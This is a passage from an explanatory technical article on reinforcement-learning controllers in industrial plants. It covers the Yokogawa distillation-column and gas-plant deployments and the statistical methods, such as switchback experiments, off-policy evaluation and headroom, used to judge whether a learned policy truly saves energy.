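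The kernel is a formula for how similar two states are. It lets the algorithm apply what it learned at a liquid level of 50% to a level of 51%, but hardly at all to 80%. The factorial part splits the decision by valve. Four valves with five possible moves each have 5⁴ = 625 combinations, but choosing each valve's move separately leaves only 20 options to consider. Separate choices can miss cases where the right move for one valve depends on another valve, so Yokogawa also used its knowledge of how control loops affect each other.

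In *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020) tested the version without the factorial part on three connected water tanks. The policy moved one valve to control the level in the last tank. A trial consisted of 200 two-second steps, and 30 trials took about four hours. That is 6,000 decisions, compared with the 200,000 needed on the helicopter testbed. On a column where the controller acts every 15 minutes, even 6,000 decisions would take about two months.

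An algorithm that needs few trials therefore suits slow plants. At Yokkaichi, however, the policy trained in a simulator, so needing few trials reduced the simulation rather than the experimenting on the column. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Kanokogi also attributes the low number of trials to plant knowledge that Yokogawa built into the algorithm.

### From the simulator to the valves

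The project took 18 months, from August 2020 to February 2022. Yokogawa (2022), in a joint statement with JSR, and Sakura describe these steps:

1. Build a simulator of the plant from design information and operating data, and train the policy in it.
2. Run the policy on past records to check that it is stable and see what it would have done when problems occurred.
3. Give it live data and ask experienced operators whether they agree with its choices. If its behaviour is hard to explain or the energy benefit is unclear, go back to training.
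4. For six months, show its recommendations to operators, who type the ones they accept into the control system.
5. Let the policy move the valves itself, within limits set by fixed rules.

The plant's alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed active. Operators could also switch the policy off and return to normal operation. During the first weeks of direct control, several operators phoned to ask whether they could switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

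Yokogawa has since changed the first step. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that learns from two years of operating records. The simulator could have the same weakness as the networks at the Trane sites, which learned the baseline controller's habits instead of the effects of its settings. Records of manual operation may reduce this problem, because two operators can respond differently to the same situation. But the article reports no test of whether the simulator correctly predicts the effects of unusual valve movements.

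### Thirty-five days, then four years

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy controlled the column for 840 hours without an operator taking over, and all the product met its specification. The companies had decided beforehand that 30 days would count as success, according to Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa's article in Chemical Processing, *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. The run ended only because the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance.

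The run is good evidence that the policy can operate the column, but weak evidence that it improved product quality. Hasegawa writes that the plant already made good product except during occasional brief upsets, and that quality during the trial equalled that of average periods of normal operation. If upsets occurred at random, on average once every two months, a 35-day run would have a 56% chance of containing none, with or without the policy.

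The test continued after the shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system. By then it had operated through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Sakura reports more than four years of operation without problems caused by the model. That is much longer than the three days in Darmstadt, and the companies don't describe any daily retraining like that at the Trane sites. Feedback is a likely reason the policy has kept working. If the level falls for a reason the simulator didn't include, the policy still receives the measured level and can correct it.

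Four years without a problem still leaves some uncertainty about reliability. If problems occurred at an average rate of three every four years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The companies haven't published how many hours the policy was in control or how often operators switched it off, which would also help in judging its reliability.

Their accounts also differ on what happened after the 2022 shutdown. The 2023 announcement states that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant, and Donepudi and colleagues write that it needed no retraining. But the ENEOS case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. Both may be true if the old model would have worked but the team replaced it anyway, in which case the 2022 record is weaker evidence that an unchanged policy can control a modified plant.

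### Forty per cent less steam than what?

A controller can run for years and still waste steam, so stable operation and measured improvement need different evidence. Besides the two large plants, Yokogawa reports results from an experimental furnace in a February 2023 announcement, and from a pilot at a Japanese brewery in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). The table lists each claim with its baseline.

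| Site | Claimed improvement | Compared with | Period measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | 40% less steam and related CO₂ | Manual control | Not stated; test lasted about a year | Yokogawa, March 2023 |
| Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Not stated | Not stated; "initial results" | Yokogawa, October 2025 |
| Brewery pilot | Fermentation in 240 hours instead of 336 | Usual practice | Not stated | Chemical Processing, December 2025 |
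| Experimental furnace | Settles in about 10 minutes instead of 30 | Automatically tuned PID | Not stated | Yokogawa, February 2023 |

The 40% refers to the steam that operators previously used to maintain the liquid level. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, says in the podcast that the customer calculated the figure. The companies don't give the amount of steam in tonnes or explain how they adjusted for weather, production and the supply of waste heat.

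Waste heat could greatly affect steam use. Suppose the column needs 1,000 kW, half from waste heat and half from steam. If the policy uses 700 kW of waste heat, steam use falls from 500 to 300 kW, a saving of 40%, although the column uses as much heat as before. But steam use would fall just as much under manual control if other parts of the plant supplied another 200 kW of waste heat that the operators could use.

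Even with a perfect adjustment for waste heat, a comparison with manual operation would measure the benefit of automating the valves, not of learning. An operator who adjusts them every 15 minutes has reason to keep some extra steam flowing in case the waste heat drops. A controller that reacts within a minute needs a smaller margin, whether it learned its rules or an engineer wrote them. A conventional controller can also operate both valves at once, which a member of the plant's staff says a person cannot do.

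The failed attempts at conventional automation are some evidence that learning mattered, since the plant's staff had good reason to want them to work. However, the companies don't say how long engineers tried, which APC method they used or how close they came. Data from the six months when operators typed in the policy's recommendations could also help show whether learning mattered. If steam use had already fallen in that period, faster reactions could not explain the whole saving.

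A plant choosing between a learned policy and a conventional project needs to know the answer, though ENEOS Materials may not, because it now has a working controller for a task that kept its operators busy day and night. Donepudi and colleagues criticise APC because it typically takes seven or eight months to install, but Gopalakrishnan expects an FKDPP project to take one to two years.

### Aramco's gas plant and the standard product

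At Fadhili, the policies control acid gas removal, in which a liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then heats the liquid to drive out the absorbed gases so that the plant can reuse the liquid. Yokogawa trained the policies in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions.

The October 2025 announcement describes the savings as initial results from an evaluation that was still under way. More than a year later, they appear to be the only public figures. If "amine usage" means the amount in circulation, the three savings are probably connected, because circulating less liquid takes less steam for heating and less power for pumping.

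The plant also needs less amine when the incoming gas contains less acid gas, so steam per tonne of acid gas removed would be a more useful measure. And circulating less amine can leave more hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas. The announcement mentions better stability and less manual intervention, but gives no figures for the purity of the treated gas.

Installing such a policy has become easier. In November 2026, Yokogawa made its AI functions standard in CENTUM R7.02, the latest version of its plant control system (Yokogawa, 2026). The policy runs in the same device as the PID loops, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), whereas it previously ran on a separate computer. This is practical because a trained policy needs little computation during operation. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) notes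 this as an advantage over model predictive control. The release doesn't show how many plants will use the function.

Other suppliers publish even less evidence. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* advertises a 60% reduction in control error but doesn't name the plant or the baseline controller.

### Comparisons with conventional controllers

The companies have published no controlled comparison with a well-tuned conventional controller at either Yokkaichi or Fadhili. Donepudi and colleagues call the 35 days a "controlled trial" but describe no second controller. The available comparisons come from test equipment and simulators.

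In the water-tank experiment, the learned policy brought the level close to its target in 82 seconds, while PID control took 208. Takami and colleagues had tuned the PID controller with a rule from 1942 that often makes the level overshoot, so an engineer could probably have tuned it better. After settling, PID stayed closer to the 30% target, averaging 29.96% against 31.36% for the policy. Another version of the policy, which read the sensors once per step instead of four times, never settled reliably. Both versions had to fill an empty tank, as in training, whereas a production column mostly has to hold a level against disturbances.

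The test against the strongest baseline was run in a simulator. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) found that a close successor of FKDPP performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller. This is more modest than Yokogawa's 2018 claim that FKDPP went far beyond conventional control and manual operation. Equal performance is still useful, because the algorithm was not given the plant's equations. However, it learned by trying actions in the simulator, so the method still requires someone to build one.

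Engineers also have to tune the learning algorithm itself, and Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce that work in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*. In a fair trial, engineers would therefore spend similar amounts of time on the learned policy and the conventional controller.

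## Estimating how much of a result is due to the policy

Many of the savings reported from working plants are uncertain because engineers can measure a plant's energy use under the policy but have to estimate what it would have been under the baseline controller in the same hours.

The policy's effect is the difference between these two outcomes. Let x stand for all the external conditions over some period, and let Y_π(x) be the energy or cost if controller π runs the plant throughout. Writing π₀ for the baseline controller, the effect is

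$$\Delta(x) = Y_{\pi_0}(x) - Y_{\pi}(x)$$

A positive value is a saving. Only the external conditions have to be the same for both controllers. Water temperatures and stored heat must be allowed to differ, because the policy works by changing them. Y should also include any costs that the policy moves elsewhere, such as extra heating in the room next door. To correct for heat flow between rooms, *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) proposes a method that uses measured room temperatures and needs no estimate of the baseline's energy use.

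In a simulator, engineers can calculate both terms. They save the random numbers that generate the weather, demand or incoming material, and run each controller on the same sequence, so much of the luck cancels out. If each controller's score has a standard deviation of 10 between runs, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 under matching conditions, their difference has a standard deviation of 4.5. It would be 14.1 if each controller got its own conditions, so matching them gives the same precision with a tenth as many runs. The external conditions need their own stream of random numbers, because otherwise one extra random event inside the plant can change all the weather that follows.

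A replay measures the policy's effect in the simulator, which may differ from its effect in the plant, as the Darmstadt trial showed. In a plant, each hour runs under one controller and can't be repeated under another.

### Three percentages from the same readings

Suppose a plant uses these amounts of energy per hour:

| Conditions | Baseline | Policy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool hours | 100 | 80 | 20% |
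| Hot hours | 300 | 294 | 2% |

If 70% of the policy's hours but only 30% of the baseline's are cool, the policy averages 144.2 units and the baseline 240, a raw saving of 95.8 units, or 40%. With the policy's mix of hours, the baseline would have averaged 160 units. The weather therefore accounts for 80 units of the saving and the policy for 15.8.

With equal numbers of cool and hot hours, the averages are 200 and 187 units, a saving of 6.5%. The mean of the two percentages in the table is 11%.

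The 40% is how much less energy the plant used in one set of hours than in the other, whatever the reason. The 6.5% is how much less it would use under the policy than under the rules over a period with equal numbers of cool and hot hours, which is what matters for the electricity bill if the price is constant. The 11% is the average of the hourly percentage cuts, which gives an hour of low energy use the same weight as an hour of high use. It may help engineers judge how widely the policy improves on the rules, but it overstates the energy saved here.

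If w_b is the share of hours in condition b, the last two figures are

$$\frac{\sum_b w_b\,\Delta_b}{\sum_b w_b\,Y_{\pi_0,b}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_b w_b\,\frac{\Delta_b}{Y_{\pi_0,b}}$$

Even the energy saving depends on the site. The same policy would save 9.9% where 70% of hours are cool and 4.3% where 30% are. An operator should therefore ask for the saving in each condition and weight it by that condition's share of hours in an ordinary year at their own plant.

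### Before-and-after models

Energy auditors usually fit a statistical model to a year of data from before a change, then use it to predict what the building would have used afterwards without the change. The estimated saving is the predicted use minus the measured use:

$$\text{saving} = \sum_{d} \left( f(X_d) - E_d \right)$$

Here E_d is the energy used on day d after the change, X_d is that day's weather, and f is the fitted model. A common choice for f has a constant base load, a heating term that grows as the outdoor temperature falls below one threshold, and a cooling term that grows as it rises above another.

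Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, tested such models on 3,000 simulated French homes. They fitted each model to one year and predicted energy use in another. Nothing about the building changed between the two years, so the correct saving was zero. Predicting the first year's average use for every day gave a typical error of 5.9% of annual use. The best models, which included temperature and sunshine, reduced this to about 1.2%. Weather alone can therefore produce an apparent saving of several per cent, and even a good model has an error that could hide a saving of 1%.

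The stated uncertainty can also be wrong. If the model predicts too little energy on one day, it often does so the next day too, so treating the days as independent makes the interval too narrow. Some methods that account for this produced 95% intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time in the simulated homes. In an earlier test on 537 real commercial buildings, which Gondian and Thiery discuss, the best 95% intervals contained the true value only 71% of the time.

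The methods may have been poor, or some of the real buildings may have changed between the two years. An operator has the same difficulty, because a before-and-after model attributes the effects of all changes to the policy, including those of a cleaned chiller or an empty floor. Such a model is reasonable when the change being measured is hard to reverse, such as new insulation, but most controllers can be switched back in minutes.

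Some researchers estimate the baseline with a physics simulator instead of a fitted model. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) suggests that reporting standards could rule out comparisons with these simulated baselines, or require a confidence interval that reflects the simulator's accuracy.

### Taking turns

In an *alternating test*, also called a switchback experiment, two controllers take turns running the same plant, so slow changes such as fouling affect both about equally. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* compared this approach with before-and-after models, using two years of data from 639 buildings. The researchers calculated what a different rule for the chilled-water temperature would have saved and applied that saving to the records, so they knew the true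 saving. Choosing the controller at random at fixed intervals typically took 36 weeks instead of 104 and improved accuracy by a median of 74%. It was also much less affected by unrelated changes, such as a new pattern of occupancy. Because the saving was calculated, the study probably missed some of the carry-over from one controller to the next that a real plant would have.

*Carry-over* is the effect of one controller's actions on measurements made after the other takes over. Suppose a plant needs 1,000 units of energy a day under either controller, but the policy leaves 50 units' worth of cooling undone each day for the next day's controller. If the policy ran permanently, it would save nothing, because each day it would have to make up the cooling it had left undone the day before. If the two controllers alternate daily, the policy uses 950 units and the baseline 1,050, an apparent saving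 of 9.5%.

Discarding the first two hours after each changeover, as the Trane analysis did, helps only if the previous policy's influence fades quickly. If that influence decays exponentially with a time constant of 12 hours, 85% remains after two hours and 14% after a day.

Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, worked out how to schedule such a test without a model of the plant. They assume that an outcome depends only on which controller ran in the current step and the m steps before it. The quantity of interest is the average difference between running the policy for all m + 1 steps and running the baseline for all of them, which is the effect of adopting the policy permanently. If W_t records which controller ran at step t (1 for the policy, 0 for the baseline), they estimate the effect by

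$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} Y_t \left[ \frac{\mathbb{1}\{W_{t-m} = \dots = W_t = 1\}}{\Pr(W_{t-m} = \dots = W_t = 1)} - \frac{\mathbb{1}\{W_{t-m} = \dots = W_t = 0\}}{\Pr(W_{t-m} = \dots = W_t = 0)} \right]$$

This is the policy's outcome minus the baseline's, so if Y is energy use, a saving is negative. Each indicator 𝟙 is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a measurement counts only if the same controller has been running long enough. Dividing by the probability of that condition compensates for the measurements left out. For example, with four steps, m = 1 and a coin flip before each step, if the coin gives policy, policy, baseline, baseline, only steps 2 and 4 count. Each required pair of flips has probability one quarter, so the estimate is (4Y₂ − 4Y₄)/3.

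Switching more often gives more independent comparisons but leaves fewer usable measurements. Bojinov and colleagues proved that the design with the smallest worst-case error flips a fair coin about once per carry-over length, except that the first and last stretches are twice as long. In a 12-step experiment with a carry-over of two steps, the flips come before steps 1, 5, 7 and 9.

Underestimating how long carry-over lasts is worse than overestimating it. In one simulation by Bojinov and colleagues, the true effect was 3 and carry-over lasted two steps. Researchers who assumed one step would have got 2 on average. Assuming three steps still gave the right answer on average, but with a variance about 50% higher. Researchers can test the length by running two designs with different assumptions and comparing the results, but Bojinov and colleagues recommend a trial more than 100 times as long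 as the assumed carry-over for each comparison.

Choosing the controller by coin toss matters because, if the two controllers strictly alternate each day, the policy never runs two days in a row and the data cannot show what happens on a second consecutive day. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) excludes fixed cycles from its standard designs. Random scheduling also allows a simple check for chance results. Engineers keep the measurements fixed, generate thousands of new random schedules by computer, and count how often a schedule gives a larger difference than the one observed. Strict alternation has only two possible schedules, one starting with each controller, which is too few for this check to be useful.

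### How long a trial has to be

Carry-over favours long turns, but correlated errors often favour short ones. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments*, show why with a simple example. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in two neighbouring periods, each with variance σ² and with correlation ρ. If one controller runs in both periods, the errors add up. If the controllers swap, the errors partly cancel:

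$$\mathrm{Var}(e_1+e_2) = 2\sigma^2(1+\rho), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e_1-e_2) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With ρ at 0.7, the first variance is almost six times the second. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend frequent switching when carry-over is weak and errors are positively correlated, and less frequent switching when carry-over is strong. They had ride-hailing companies in mind, where demand drops overnight and each day starts more or less afresh. In a building with heavy walls or a large water tank, the effects of one day carry over to the next, so each policy is more likely to need long turns.

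The cost of long turns is easy to estimate. Suppose that daily energy use still varies by σ after an adjustment for weather, and each controller runs on half the days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving δ at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about

$$n = 4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 31\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent days. With σ at 10% of daily use and δ at 5%, that is 125 days.

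Neighbouring days are rarely independent. If ρ is the correlation between one day's error and the next, and it fades geometrically over longer gaps, then k consecutive days contain as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{j}{k}\right)\rho^{\,j}}$$

independent ones. For long periods, this approaches k(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), the correction in the auditing formula that Gondian and Thiery tested. The table uses ρ = 0.5.

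| Schedule | Independent days per week | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip every day, no carry-over | 7 | 18 |
| Coin flip every week, no carry-over | 2.9 | 44 |
| Coin flip every week, first two days discarded | 2.2 | 56 |

Daily coin flips give the full seven days because the random order stops the correlation from favouring either controller on average. With weekly turns and two days of carry-over, answering the same question takes more than a year. Detecting a saving of 9%, the smaller of the two Trane results, would take about 17 weeks with that weekly schedule and less than six with daily coin flips. Detecting a saving of 2.5% would take more than four years with the weekly schedule.

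Adjusting better for weather can help more than running a longer trial. If the adjustment halves σ, the trial takes a quarter of the time, so the last schedule would need 14 weeks instead of 56. Engineers can also group similar periods and randomly assign half of each group to each controller, which prevents one controller from getting most of the hot weeks by chance.

Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good makes a false success more likely. To avoid this, the Center for the Built Environment's *Novel M&V* (2024) describes a method that sets the stopping rules in advance and checks them repeatedly as data arrive. The method's developers tried it in a building in Chicago.

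### Matching and regression

*Matching* compares hours under the policy with similar hours under the baseline. The Trane analysis did this when it sorted hours by outdoor temperature and load. *Regression* fits an equation to all the hours at once:

$$E_t = g(X_t) - \beta(X_t)\,W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The function g is the baseline's expected energy use in conditions X_t, β is the policy's saving in those conditions, and W_t is 1 when the policy is in control. Letting β vary with the conditions avoids assuming the same saving in cool and hot weather.

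Both methods need each controller to have run in each kind of condition. If the policy never ran above 35 °C, matching gives no estimate for hours above that temperature. Regression may give one, but only by extending a curve beyond the data. Wide bands can also leave a bias. If a "cool" band covers 5 to 20 °C and the policy ran mostly near 5 °C, part of its apparent saving is still due to the weather.

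Letting people decide which controller runs causes a more serious problem. If operators switch to the baseline whenever a pump sounds wrong, the baseline runs during the difficult hours. Unless someone records the sound, adjusting for temperature or load cannot remove the resulting bias. Randomly assigning the controller prevents this bias, so regression only has to reduce the remaining unexplained variation. An estimate from ordinary operating records depends on having measured everything that influenced both the choice of controller and the energy use.

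Some variables should be left out of the adjustment because the policy affects them. If warmer supply water reduces the load from 500 to 480 tons, comparing hours with equal load removes that reduction from the estimate. But adjusting for load can also remove some of the effect of heat left over from the previous controller, as it may have done at the Trane sites. It is safer to adjust for variables that no controller can change, such as outdoor temperature and production orders, and to handle this carry-over through the schedule.

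### Why old logs can't score a new policy

An operator would prefer to know whether a policy is better before installing it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would have performed, using records from a different controller. Its best-known method gives more weight to records in which the old controller happened to do what the new policy would do. In the notation of Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, adapted to states s and actions a, the estimate is

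$$\hat{R}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

If the old controller chose an action 10% of the time and the new policy would choose it 50% of the time, each record with that action counts five times. To see why this works, take the average over the old controller's choices in one state, where r(s, a) is the expected reward:

$$\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid s)>0} \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\, r(s,a) = \sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid s)>0} \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$$

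The old controller's probabilities cancel, leaving the new policy's expected reward. But the sum includes only actions that the old controller sometimes took, so the method in effect gives all other actions a reward of zero.

If hand-written rules always choose the same action k(s) in state s, as they did at the Trane sites, the sum has only one term, π(k(s) | s) r(s, k(s)). Suppose the rules always set 44 °F and the new policy always sets 46 °F. Every record gets a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero. If the reward is the negative of energy use, zero is the best possible score, as though the plant used no energy. If the new policy agrees with the rules in half the records, it appears to use roughly half the energy.

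Collecting more of the same records doesn't help. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one is worth −0.7. If the logs lack 60% of the bad policy's actions, and each would have earned −1, the bad policy's estimated value rises to −0.1, and even unlimited data of this kind can't distinguish the two policies. Dividing by the sum of the weights is a common refinement, but it gives zero divided by zero when no record matches the policy's actions.

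Randomness in the old controller solves the problem for single decisions but not for long sequences, because the weights multiply. If the old controller chooses between two settings by coin flip every five minutes, the chance that its choices match a given policy's for an hour is 1 in 4,096. An hour that matches gets a weight of 4,096 and dominates the estimate. In Wen and colleagues' simulations of alternating tests, estimators based on such weights had much larger errors than the alternatives.

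Sachdeva and colleagues propose three partial remedies: forbid actions that are not in the logs, predict their rewards with a model, or consider only policies that rarely choose them. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that such remedies cannot handle fully deterministic logs or entirely new actions. If a model predicts the rewards, the estimate is only as good as its predictions for untried settings, which were the weak point of the networks at the Trane sites. *Doubly robust* methods add a weighted correction to the model's prediction, but the correction is zero when every weight is zero.

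Online advertising has the same difficulty, since the highest bidder always wins the auction. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) notes that business or performance reasons often prevent companies from randomising these systems. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) constructs the weights from users' clicks rather than from the system's choices alone. A chiller plant has no obvious counterpart to those clicks.

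Deterministic logs do contain some information about an action's effect near the points where a rule changes its action. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases close to these points. If a rule starts a second chiller at 500 tons, hours at 495 and 505 tons are otherwise much alike, so comparing them indicates how the second chiller affects energy use. The result applies only near 500 tons and doesn't show whether one chiller would be better at 800.

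### How much could any policy have saved?

A small measured effect may mean that the policy is poor or that there was little to gain. To distinguish these cases, let C_π(s) be the expected cost over a fixed period when controller π starts in state s, averaged over the external conditions that may follow. Let Π_safe be the set of all controllers that respect the plant's physical and safety limits. The *headroom* is

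$$H(s) = C_{\pi_0}(s) - \min_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} C_{\pi}(s)$$

If the baseline respects the limits, H(s) is never negative, and no safe policy can save more than H(s). The fraction of headroom that a policy captures is its saving divided by H(s).

In the earlier example, suppose the best safe controller would use 60 units in a cool hour and 293 in a hot one. The policy saves 20 of the 40 units it could save in a cool hour and 6 of the 7 in a hot one. By this measure, it does better in hot hours, although its percentage saving there is a tenth of that in cool hours.

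Nobody knows the best safe controller for a real plant, but engineers can estimate a range for the headroom. The best safe controller tested so far gives a lower limit. In a simulator, an optimiser with full foresight, like the one for the sorting machine, gives a loose upper limit. Errors in the simulator affect both limits.

Good and bad policies can look alike when headroom is close to zero, as in the simulated waste-sorting plant with twelve containers and one press. A trial in such conditions can show that a policy is safe, but not whether it is better than the baseline. A trial run only in mild weather may instead show a large saving that won't last through the summer.

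### Separating the policy from what surrounds it

Masks and safety checks can hide differences between policies. If a safety layer caps the water setpoint at 45 °F, a policy that outputs 46 °F has the same effect as one that outputs 60 °F. Masks and safety checks can also produce results that are wrongly credited to the policy. In the Darmstadt network, even random choices would have met the minimum running time, because the mask enforced it. Installation projects often improve the old rules and repair sensors too, and the resulting gains can be mistaken for the policy's effect.

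Suppose that a plant's average daily energy use under comparable conditions is:

| Controller | Energy |
|---|---|
| Rules as the team found them | 1,000 |
| Rules after retuning | 940 |
| Random valid actions, same mask and fallback | 970 |
| Learned policy, same mask and fallback | 900 |

The whole project saved 10%, but the policy used only 4.3% less than the retuned rules. An operator deciding whether to pay for the policy needs the 4.3% figure. The baseline should have the same repaired sensors and relaxed limits as the policy, and a similar amount of tuning time.

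Choosing valid actions at random shows how much the mask achieves without learning. Here, random actions use 70 units more than the policy, so the policy's choices within the mask matter. If they used only 905 units, the mask and fallback would explain almost all of the difference from the retuned rules. This test should be run in a simulator, because random switching could wear out real machines. Adding a third controller would also make a live trial 50% longer for the same precision in each comparison.

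The hours under the fallback controller need careful accounting because it often takes over after the policy has caused a problem. Suppose the baseline uses 100 units an hour. The policy uses 80 an hour for four hours by letting the water warm up, and the fallback then uses 180 in the fifth hour to cool it down. Both approaches use 500 units in five hours. Counting only the hours when the policy was in control gives a false saving of 20%.

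A fair comparison counts each period under the controller that the schedule chose, even if another one took over. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of installing the policy together with its fallback. Bojinov and colleagues assume that the assigned controller always runs, so when overrides are frequent, their method also estimates this combined effect.

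Engineers should report how often the safety layer changed an action, by how much, and what share of hours the fallback ran. Suppose the saving is 8% on days when the policy is in use. If the fallback ran for 1% of the time and few actions were changed, the saving is probably due to the policy. If the safety layer changed 60% of the actions, the result is weak evidence of how the policy would perform without that layer or with a different one. Recording both the requested and the executed action lets engineers check whether a new version of the policy needs less correction.

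Alongside the overall saving, engineers should report results by state, such as bands of temperature and load. For each band, they should give the hours under each controller, the saving, its uncertainty and the override rate. A policy that saves energy where headroom is large and matches the baseline elsewhere is behaving as expected. Large savings at full capacity would be a reason to check the meters. Engineers should choose the bands before seeing the results, because among 20 bands with no true effect, on average one will appear significant at the 5% level by chance.
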